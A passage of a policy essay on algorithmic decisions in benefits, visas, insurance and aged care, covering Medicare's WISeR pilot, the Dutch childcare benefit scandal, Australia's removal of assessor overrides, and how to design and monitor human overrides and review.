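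Canada uses a cautious version for visitor visas. Its immigration department, IRCC, began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and by January 2022 had models for every other country too, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*. The models sort applications and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones, such as those from certain people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years (IRCC, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022). An officer then decides whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, according to a government answer to Parliament published by openparliament.ca. Officers assess the remaining applications in full. IRCC (2022) stressed when announcing the expansion that the system never refuses applications or recommends refusal.

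The sorting may influence the officer even when the system makes no recommendation. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that found automated triage shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. In a version of the article in the Prince Albert Daily Herald, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. She argues that officers start looking for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. Another lawyer says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them.

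Lawyers mostly see clients whom officers have refused, so they cannot tell from experience how many of those clients would have got a visa without the flag. The department could find out by removing the triage label from a random set of files, giving them to officers in the usual way, and comparing their refusal rate with that of similar files that kept the label.

California has written the design into its insurance law. Insurers there may require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and often decide based on whether it is medically necessary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law already allowed a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to approve, modify, delay or deny such requests. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains that under SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act passed in 2024, insurers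 must ensure that AI, algorithms and other software do not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity.

The words "delay" and "modify" cover decisions that are not outright refusals. Software that approved six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor had asked for twelve would be modifying the request, even if the letter began with an approval. Software that left a request in a queue for a month would be delaying treatment without refusing it. The list does not mention approving, but the Petrie-Flom Center also describes the law as requiring a professional to make an individual determination for each member of a plan. An insurer should therefore get legal advice before assuming that software may approve requests on its own.

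### Medicare's WISeR model

The largest body of evidence on this design comes from Medicare, the American public health insurance for people 65 and older and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare seldom requires approval before treatment. But in January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays (CMS, *WISeR Participant Guide*, 2026).

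A private technology company handles the requests in each state. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to move towards automatic approvals wherever possible, and that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the programme's term for a refusal in advance. The companies' guide lists dismissal as a separate outcome. A designer who copies the rule should extend it to dismissals for missing paperwork, since they also leave the patient no closer to treatment.

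In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were initially refused. This is some evidence that they were not simply agreeing with the first result, and it suggests that the first stage was holding back a lot of care that met the rules. The figures cover one state in the early months, and they don't show whether physicians reviewed a refusal before it reached the requesting doctor or after that doctor had asked again.

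Elsewhere the results look worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the programme, sued for CMS's records. EFF (2026) reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. A clinician was supposed to review each refusal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and patterns of denial that raised questions. High refusal rates don't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these services on the grounds that doctors overuse them.

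Money may be part of the explanation. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for a refusal unless it is overturned when the doctor resubmits the request or appeals. CMS pays companies less if they score poorly for accuracy and timeliness, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5 to 10 percent. For example, a company paid 100 for each of 1,000 correct refusals would earn 100,000. Adding 200 wrong refusals that nobody contests would raise that to 120,000, or 108,000 after a 10 percent penalty. CMS has stronger sanctions, such as removing an inaccurate company from the programme, and companies bear the cost of repeated requests. But *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

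An agency that requires a person to make every refusal should check who pays that person's employer and for what, because the requirement protects applicants much less if the employer earns more when applications are refused.

The programme has also reduced the number of treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they found falls of 15.0 percent in steroid injections and 19.5 percent in the other affected services in the first half of 2026. Neprash says they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Part of the fall could come from doctors who decided not to propose the treatment. A clinician who reviews every refusal would never see those patients, because nobody requested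 treatment for them.

### Wrong approvals can become debts

The case for letting software approve applications depends on wrong approvals doing little harm to applicants, but with cash benefits they often do real harm. Suppose an applicant should get 130 a week and the software approves 180. No official examines her application because it was approved. She spends the money on food and rent, and after a year the agency notices the error and asks for 2,600 back. If an official had examined her application and corrected the amount, she would have had less each week but no debt.

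How serious a mistaken approval is depends on who pays for it. If the applicant gave correct information, the agency could write off the overpayment, and the public would bear the cost. But if the law makes her repay whatever the cause, automatic approval shifts the risk of the agency's mistakes to people with little money. A designer should settle who pays before the software starts approving anything.

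Checking early also limits how much an applicant has to repay. If the agency samples new approvals after four weeks, the applicant above owes 200 when somebody finds the mistake. The sample should include large awards more often than small ones, because mistakes in large awards create larger debts.

In medicine, the objection is that a wrong approval may injure the patient, since CMS points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. About a month before WISeR launched, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was, according to EFF's account of the records. Approving everything is better for patients than refusing everything, but it meant that procedures CMS considered potentially harmful would go unscreened for a time.

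### Everyone else waits for a person

Automatic approval also divides applicants into those who get an answer at once and those who wait. Supporters argue that both groups gain, because officials who no longer handle simple files have more time for the difficult ones, but this is true only if the agency keeps enough officials.

Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 applications are simple and take officials three minutes each, while the other 40,000 are difficult and take eight. The simple ones need 3,000 hours of staff time and the difficult ones need 5,333. The software takes over the simple 60 percent, and a manager cuts staff time by 60 percent to match. The remaining 3,333 hours are enough for only 25,000 of the difficult applications, and the other 15,000 go into a new backlog. The average waiting time may still fall because most applicants now have no wait, so the agency has to publish the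 waiting time for cases that officials examine separately from the overall average.

In WISeR, the companies are supposed to answer within three days, but such waits have sometimes been much longer. Hanson reports that by 6 February the New Jersey company, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report* (2026), the University of Washington's hospitals told the senator that answers took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Some of the delay came from a rushed launch, and Genzeon said it had since resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Still, patients in pain had to wait even though no clinician had refused their requests.

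One remedy is a deadline after which the agency pays provisionally if nobody has examined the case. The deadline pressures the agency to provide enough reviewers, but it also increases the number of unchecked approvals, which makes the rule about debts more important.

CMS has chosen instead to exempt doctors and clinics with a good record. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) explains that they qualify if they submit at least ten requests and at least 90 percent are approved. Ten requests is a small sample, so a clinic whose requests deserve approval 80 percent of the time has about a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. An agency that uses such exemptions should therefore keep sampling the exempt cases.

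### When the choice of cases discriminates

All of these designs treat examination by a person as a protection. For thousands of Dutch parents it was the start of their trouble.

The Dutch childcare benefit reimburses working parents for part of what they pay for childcare. The tax administration paid it in advance and corrected the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, to score how likely each new one was to be wrong. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

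An official looked at those parents' files, and no software refused them. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given a high score. She knew only that something was supposed to be wrong, and a reviewer in that position is likely to search the file until she finds a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. For years the tax administration treated such small failings as grounds to reclaim the whole benefit, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials also selected parents without the model, by investigating all the customers of particular childcare agencies, and the harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm. Those rules would have ruined some families even if the selection had been fair, but the biased selection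 made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be among them.

Selection can also produce its own evidence. Take two groups of 50,000 applicants, each with an error rate of 3 percent. The system flags 4,000 people from the first group and 1,000 from the second, and within each group it does no better than chance:

first group: 4,000 × 0.03 = 120 errors found

second group: 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 errors found

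In the agency's records, 80 percent of the errors found now come from the first group, although files from both groups are equally likely to be wrong. If the system learns from the number of errors in each group rather than the share of reviewed files that were wrong, it will flag the first group even more next year. A random sample protects against this because it draws from both groups in proportion to their size.

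An agency should therefore compare, for each group, how often the system flags people and how often the flagged files turn out to be wrong. In this example, the error rate among flagged files is 3 percent for both groups, but one group faces four times as many examinations, so the equal error rates don't show that the system is fair. Removing nationality from the model may not be enough, because a postcode or type of job can stand in for it. The agency needs some data on group membership to make these comparisons, and it should keep that data away from the model and the officials who examine cases.

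Deciding what to tell the reviewer is harder. The Dutch officials knew too little, but a reviewer who sees "high risk" on a file may be too ready to refuse it. For another of its tools, which looks for signs of fraud, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) describes a two-step process with a person involved, meant to guard against officers refusing an application simply because the system flagged it. For benefits, the most useful flag would give the reviewer a fact to check and leave out the score. If the flag reads "Two employers reported wages for the same week", the reviewer knows which document to ask for, and the applicant can respond. If the system cannot supply such a fact, the agency should mix the flagged file in with the randomly selected ones, so that the official examines it without knowing it was flagged.

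## Letting an assessor depart from the calculated result

An official who examines a case can help the applicant only if she has the power to change the result. She can correct the data and have the software recalculate, for example by raising a bathing rating from 2 to 3 because she misheard the applicant. Or she can override the result without changing the data, for example by awarding level 3 when the score gives level 2.

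Australia's aged care system allows corrections but very few overrides. Since 1 November 2025, assessors using the Integrated Assessment Tool have had to accept the level of home care it calculates, even if they are sure it is too low.

### From an interview to a budget and a place in the queue

Each of Support at Home's eight funding classes has a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). *Support at Home classifications 1-8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care, lists the yearly budgets from November 2025. They range from A$10,731 in class 1 to A$78,106 in class 8, with A$21,966 in class 3 and A$29,696 in class 4. If the tool puts a person in class 3 instead of class 4, their budget is A$7,730 a year lower.

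Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do for herself. The second covers how well her needs are already met, for example by a husband who helps her wash. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The assessor supplies the answers, using up to 11 clinically validated questionnaires as the case requires.

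Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the criteria for each class. According to an internal email of October 2025, the rules spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations behind the third. A regression estimates from past cases how much each factor adds. The email's writer thought independent experts could still examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. But without these equations, an assessor who had the rules and a full set of answers could not have worked out the class herself.

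A second algorithm assigns each Support at Home applicant a priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The category affects how long applicants wait and how much money they get at first. People in the urgent category always receive full funding, while others may receive an interim 60 percent, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). In class 5, which pays A$39,697 a year, 60 percent is about A$23,818. That is closer to the class 3 budget than to the class 4 budget, so a mistake about priority can cost an applicant as much as a mistake about need while the interim funding lasts. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and was given a wait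 of ten to eleven months by the system.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The department began a three-month trial of the tool in April 2023, mainly to gather data for refining the classification system, and collected 22,002 assessments. Experts used the answers to estimate how much support each person would need, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The algorithm therefore seems to reproduce expert opinion about need. It does not predict what happens to people who receive a given amount of care.

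The department hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to review the trial data. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, whether the questionnaires measured the right things reliably, and whether the sample over-represented people with high or low needs. It found that assessors had used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3 percent of people. This was probably because few people met the conditions for using them, but it left data on fewer than about 660 people for each scale. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

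Taylor Fry's opinion mainly concerned whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. Its review did not cover the modelling or whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding, and said the possibility of a human making the final decision was an important consideration in its opinion. The review therefore can't support a system in which no human makes the final decision.

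This helps to explain how the department can cite 22,000 live trials when Aged Care Guide says it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The trials tested the questions and supplied data for building the algorithm. To test the algorithm itself, the department would have had to compare the algorithm's results with something independent, such as the judgement of a clinician who had visited the same person but had not seen the result.

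### How assessors lost the override

In the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, according to evidence at a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors had been told otherwise and, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026), expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. HelloCare also reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, considers the final system a betrayal of what the group intended.

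The department planned to release a new edition of the assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the change took effect. It said the new edition "clarified" when assessors could override the tool. They could still do so to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care, but not to move someone from class 3 to class 4. The department made no exception for First Nations people, although it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate questionnaires.

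The department's reason was that an assessment delegate, the official who approves the outcome of an assessment, is legally required to follow the criteria in the rules, and those criteria allow only the ongoing class the tool produces. The government removed the delegate's discretion by making the criteria exact, so the rules did not need an explicit ban on overrides.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also prepared an answer for assessment organisations that might ask how anyone could know the results were correct without clinical judgement. The department's answer was that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when completing the tool. Assessors do make important judgements at that stage, but the size of the dataset doesn't show that the results are right.

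The override button stayed in the software, which prompts anyone who uses it to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to contact organisations whose overrides did not follow the guidance. Records of overrides could have shown where assessors thought the algorithm was wrong, but assessors now had instructions not to use the button.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's reply

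On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report concluding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and one on a body to audit such decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as saying that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

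The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. He gave the trials limited weight because they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm.

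The department had not checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. An unqualified assessor may enter poor answers, which makes the calculated class less reliable, but she is also a poor choice to override it.

The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many outcomes were inappropriate, and complaints like the one about the mother with a neurological disease show what can go wrong. Without a representative sample, though, nobody can tell whether the tool misclassifies one person in a hundred or one in five. The report provides good evidence of failures in law, transparency and supervision, and it calls for an independent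 clinical evaluation to address what it could not measure.

Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for passing complex cases to someone else with the power to change the result. Anderson doubted this process would be sufficient. EconoTimes reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms is due in the first half of 2027.

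The Senate committee examining Support at Home made 19 recommendations in an interim report in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises an ABC news story. One was to change the law to permit human intervention "at the point of assessment". The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, and Labor senators reserved their views until the final report. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the human override.

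The committee's and the government's proposals differ in when the applicant gets the right result. If the assessor can change the result during the assessment, the first letter can contain the correct class, whereas a separate review may leave the applicant with too little care in the meantime. A fresh assessment would also take time. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

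### Nurses' discretion in Arkansas

Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses there had assessed disabled people on a Medicaid home-care programme and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed. The state kept the nurses' interviews but used an algorithm to set the hours, sorting people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Officials wanted to make the decisions more consistent.

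*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. The algorithm cut her help from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who visited her could not change the result.

Lawsuits then revealed several faults. A software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Incorrect coding of cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, lowering hours for most of them. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who brought the cases, also found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a man because he was an amputee, a literally true answer that made him look healthier than he was.

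In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system, mainly because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The court did not decide how many hours anyone needed. As in Australia, the case depended on how the government had introduced the algorithm, while evidence about its accuracy emerged during the litigation.

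An override would have helped with some of these faults more than others. A nurse could have corrected the amputee's answer if she had understood how the algorithm would use it. For cerebral palsy, test cases would have been a better safeguard, because one coding error affected everybody with the condition. Even so, nurses who could override results would probably have done so repeatedly for these patients, and somebody looking at the records could have asked why. Because nurses lacked that power, the state had to learn about the fault from a lawsuit.

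### Computer-generated disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians, is adopting a similar arrangement. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, it is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of a person's support needs. Critics call this "robo-planning". The assessment will use an interview-based questionnaire called I-CAN. Under 2024 amendments, the minister sets the method for turning an assessment into a budget.

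The method for turning an NDIS assessment into a budget needs the closest reading. If it says exactly how each assessment becomes a sum of money, officials may have no power to choose another sum, whatever the Act says elsewhere about individual needs. Aged care assessors ended up in this position. An NDIS budget may also have to cover a wider range of needs than a home-care package. One participant may need help to keep a job, and another may need someone who can interpret her speech. The government can add a power to depart from the calculated result much more easily while it is writing the method than after it has trained staff and signed contracts.

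### Reasons to keep the calculated result

One strong argument against overrides is that two people with the same needs should get the same care, whoever assesses them. If one assessor moves a fifth of her applicants up a level and her colleague moves none, the amount of care an applicant gets depends partly on which of them visits. Assessors already differ in how they rate applicants, so overrides would let differences between assessors affect the result a second time.

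Overrides also use money that other applicants need. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics, and more than 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. Suppose assessors moved a tenth of those with packages up a level, and each move cost as much as the step from class 3 to class 4:

39,000 × A$7,730 = about A$301 million a year

The same money would pay for about 13,700 new class 3 packages. An assessor sees the woman she is visiting but not the people in the queue, so she has little reason to consider them.

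This argument is weaker when the government has money left over. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year, which the minister attributed to providers' limited capacity. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the algorithm is intended to make assessments consistent, but argues that the tool also rations access and limits spending. Some rationing may be unavoidable, but if the algorithm both assesses need and limits spending, a low class can mean either that a person needs little help or that the government can't afford more, and an assessor who disagrees cannot tell which she is disputing. An agency could separate the two by recording the full assessed need and publishing the share of it that it can fund, which is how the interim payment of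 60 percent already works.

Discretion also puts pressure on assessors. An assessor who can add A$7,730 a year to a person's care has to refuse people in their own homes, in front of their children. She may find it easier to agree, and families who argue well will get more than families who don't know they can argue. If the result is binding, she can honestly say that she can't change it.

The strongest argument against letting assessors depart from the calculated result comes from research on expert judgement. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The fixed procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts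 did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. More experienced experts had no clear advantage. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which is a reason for caution about trusting an assessor because she has talked with the applicant.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied overrides at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, their choices should have worked out at least as well as the test's.

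### Does the research apply to an untested formula?

In both bodies of research, somebody could check whether the person or the calculation was right. The hiring test was built to predict performance at work, and the researchers could measure how long everyone the firms hired stayed in the job. A hospital eventually learns whether a patient had the illness.

Nobody has an equivalent measure for the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum points out that no studies show how well the tool's assessments predict which services people use or what happens to them. When an assessor wants class 4 and the tool gives class 3, either could be wrong. Good formulas usually beat experts, but that isn't enough reason to prefer the tool's result until someone has tested whether its formula is a good one.

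Defenders of the tool can point out that even a formula that only copies experts can outperform them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, fitted formulas to the diagnoses that 29 psychologists had made from patients' test results. The formulas generally predicted the true diagnosis better than the psychologists did. A formula applies an expert's usual approach every time, without the variation caused by tiredness or changes of mind. If the aged care algorithm copies the experts who scored the trial data, it may also be more reliable than they were.

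But such a formula also copies the mistakes that the experts had in common. If they underestimated how much supervision people with dementia need, the algorithm will underestimate it every time. Open Forum suggests that the tool may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex needs. It also raises the concern that errors in the 11 questionnaires compound. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm combines the answers. Independent errors partly cancel when a formula adds scores, but they do more damage when one wrong answer sends a person down the wrong branch of the rules.

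The research also mostly tested whether a formula could tell people apart, for example by predicting who was ill and who was not. A funding algorithm also has to set the right amount of support. It could rank every applicant correctly by need and still give all of them five hours too little. Evidence that it ranks people better than assessors do would not reveal this error.

Rare facts are the other difficulty. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because that fact outweighs everything in it. Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) attributes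 the few studies in which experts outperformed the formula to chance and to the experts having more information. An assessor on a home visit may have this advantage, but only if she has learned something relevant that the tool doesn't cover.

An override can therefore improve results even when the formula beats assessors overall. Suppose the formula gives the right level to 850 of 1,000 applicants, and assessors override 100 results. If 60 of those overrides correct a wrong level and 40 replace a right one, more people end up with the right level:

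850 + 60 − 40 = 870

With the figures reversed, fewer do:

850 + 40 − 60 = 830

The value of an override depends on how often assessors are right when they depart from the formula. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers were often wrong when they did so. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for aged care assessors, so the evidence does not show that restoring a free override would improve the results. It also doesn't justify removing every override from an algorithm whose accuracy is unknown.

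Before deciding whether to let assessors depart from the calculated result, an agency could test whether their judgment is more accurate than the tool's. For 1,000 applicants, it could have assessors record the level they think is right before they see the calculated one. A second clinician could then visit the applicants on whom the assessor and the tool disagree, without knowing which level came from which. The clinician should also visit some applicants on whom they agree, because both can be wrong. After six months, the agency could look at falls, hospital admissions, moves into residential care and unspent budgets. None of these is a perfect measure. An unspent budget, for example, may mean that a person received too much, could not afford the co-payment, or lived in a town where no provider had staff.

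### Designing an override

If a rating in a home help assessment is wrong, the assessor should correct it and let the software recalculate the level. She should override the level only when every rating is right and the level still doesn't fit.

If assessors can't override the calculated result, they may change the ratings to get the level they think is right. A ban on overrides can therefore leave them with as much influence as before while hiding how they use it. Suppose an applicant scores 17 and her assessor is convinced that she needs level 3, which starts at 20. The assessor can add a point each to bathing, dressing and meals. The file then describes difficulties the applicant doesn't have, but an auditor who checks the sum will find nothing wrong. Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data for much the same reason.

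#### Written reasons

The assessor should name a fact about the applicant, explain why the questionnaire misses it, and say how it changes the help the applicant needs. "Client would benefit from more support" does none of this, because it is true of nearly everyone who applies. A usable reason would be: "She has seizures about twice a month. No question covers them. Someone must be within call for the rest of that day, and five hours a week is not enough for this."

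This requirement limits overrides to cases like Meehl's broken leg. It also helps another official check the reason and gives the applicant something to dispute if the agency rejects that reason.

#### Who decides

The assessor has met the applicant, but she is also under pressure from the family to agree to a change. A second official is less exposed to that pressure and sees cases from many assessors, but knows only what is in the file. The assessor could propose another level and give her reason, and the second official could accept or reject the proposal before the letter goes out. Australia already has delegates who approve assessments, so it would not need a new layer of officials for this.

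Considering overrides would not take many more staff either. If assessors proposed them in 3 percent of 200,000 assessments a year, and each took 45 minutes to consider, the work would take 4,500 hours, which fewer than three people working 1,600 hours a year could do. At 15 percent, it would take about 14 people. The expensive part is the extra care, so an agency that objects to overrides because of cost should say that it objects to paying for that care.

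The second official also needs a deadline, such as five working days. If she misses it, the agency provides the proposed level until she answers and does not ask for the money back.

#### Upwards only, or both ways

An agency may want to let assessors raise a level but not lower it, which is reasonable if too little care does much more harm than too much. Suppose being one level too low is three times as harmful as being one level too high. An upward override then does more good than harm on average if the assessor is right more than a quarter of the time. At exactly a quarter, the good and harm are equal, because three times the 25 percent chance that she is right equals the 75 percent chance that she is wrong.

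Allowing assessors to raise the calculated result but not lower it increases the total cost, even if they make no mistakes. If the formula places 50 people in every 1,000 too low and another 50 too high, assessors will correct the first group and leave the second. A fixed budget must then cover more care, and the agency may respond by lowering the budget for every level. Allowing changes in both directions avoids this, but applicants may stop speaking openly to an assessor who can take away care that the software would have given them.

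A good compromise is to let the assessor propose an increase during the assessment, but to have the second official hear from the applicant before deciding on a reduction. The official should first tell her why the agency is considering a lower level. Most cases in which the calculated result seems to give too much care will turn out to involve a wrong rating anyway, which the assessor can correct.

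#### Limits

An agency can limit overrides better by investigating when an office exceeds a set override rate than by imposing a quota. If an office may override only 3 percent of its results and reaches that limit by October, an applicant with seizures who needs an override will get less help in November than she would have in September. The agency can also limit the size of each override, for example by requiring a second official's approval for a change of one level and a clinical panel for anything larger.

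"Exceptional circumstances" can act as a hidden quota, because officials may read the phrase as "very few people" even if a gap in the questionnaire affects thousands. Australia's new route will face this problem if many people have needs that the tool doesn't measure. Anderson proposed testing whether a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, which does not depend on how many others are in the same position.

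#### Monitoring by office and group

Suppose two offices each complete 1,000 assessments:

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides proposed | 120 | 20 |
| Overrides accepted | 90 | 18 |
| Share accepted | 75 percent | 90 percent |

A manager can't tell from the northern office's larger number of proposals, or the southern office's higher acceptance rate, which assessors have better judgement. The northern assessors may be too generous, or the southern assessors may be proposing only the most obvious cases and leaving other people with too little care. The offices may also serve different people. To find out, the agency can give both offices the same 50 anonymised files and compare what they propose.

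Override rates for individual assessors need more careful interpretation. If the normal rate is 10 percent, an assessor with 40 cases has about a one in five chance of proposing six or more overrides by luck alone, so a rate of 15 percent over so few cases is no reason to reprimand her.

Comparing override rates between groups can reveal people who are missing out on overrides. Suppose assessors override 9 percent of results for applicants who speak fluent English (72 of 800) but 3 percent for those who need an interpreter (6 of 200). If the tool suits both groups equally well, the second group should have had about 18 overrides. The other 12 people may have missed out because they could not explain circumstances the questions didn't cover, or because the assessor ran short of time. The agency should reread a sample of the interpreter group's files, including ones in which nobody proposed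 an override.

The reasons assessors give for overrides are the most useful record. If assessors cite seizures in 40 of 108 accepted overrides, the questionnaire has a gap, and applicants should not have to rely on an assessor noticing it. The agency should add a question about seizures, rerun its test cases and check whether overrides for that reason stop.

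## Giving reviewers the means to find errors

An override helps only if somebody notices that the result is wrong. The earlier comparison of ways to choose cases assumed that officials find every error in the files they open. Suppose they find half. A risk system flags 5,000 cases, 1,200 of them are wrong, and each takes six minutes to review:

staff time: 5,000 × 6 minutes = 500 hours

errors corrected: 1,200 × 0.5 = 600

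errors left in the reviewed files: 1,200 − 600 = 600

Those 600 applicants may find it harder to complain than before, because the agency can now tell them that an official examined their case.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the psychological research, notes that human overseers also sometimes introduce errors into accurate output. If the officials here wrongly change 5 percent of the 3,800 correct results, they create 190 new errors, and 790 decisions are wrong after the review.

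An agency therefore needs to know how often its reviewers change wrong results and how often they change correct ones. It can't learn either from the overall rate at which reviewers disagree with the software. A reviewer who changed 30 percent of results at random would look independent, but she would alter about 1,140 correct results and only 360 wrong ones.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

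In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to recognise a bad result, and that most research suggests people can't do so reliably.

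Part of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, which takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an official doesn't ask about a second job that the software didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an assessor confirms level 2 although her own notes describe someone who needs level 3. Green also cites studies in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones.

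He thinks the job itself is part of the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

Green also objects that human review can shift blame onto the reviewers. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had not chosen the system. A benefits agency could likewise blame an assessor for confirming a wrong care level, although other people wrote the scoring rules and decided how many files she had to finish that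 day.

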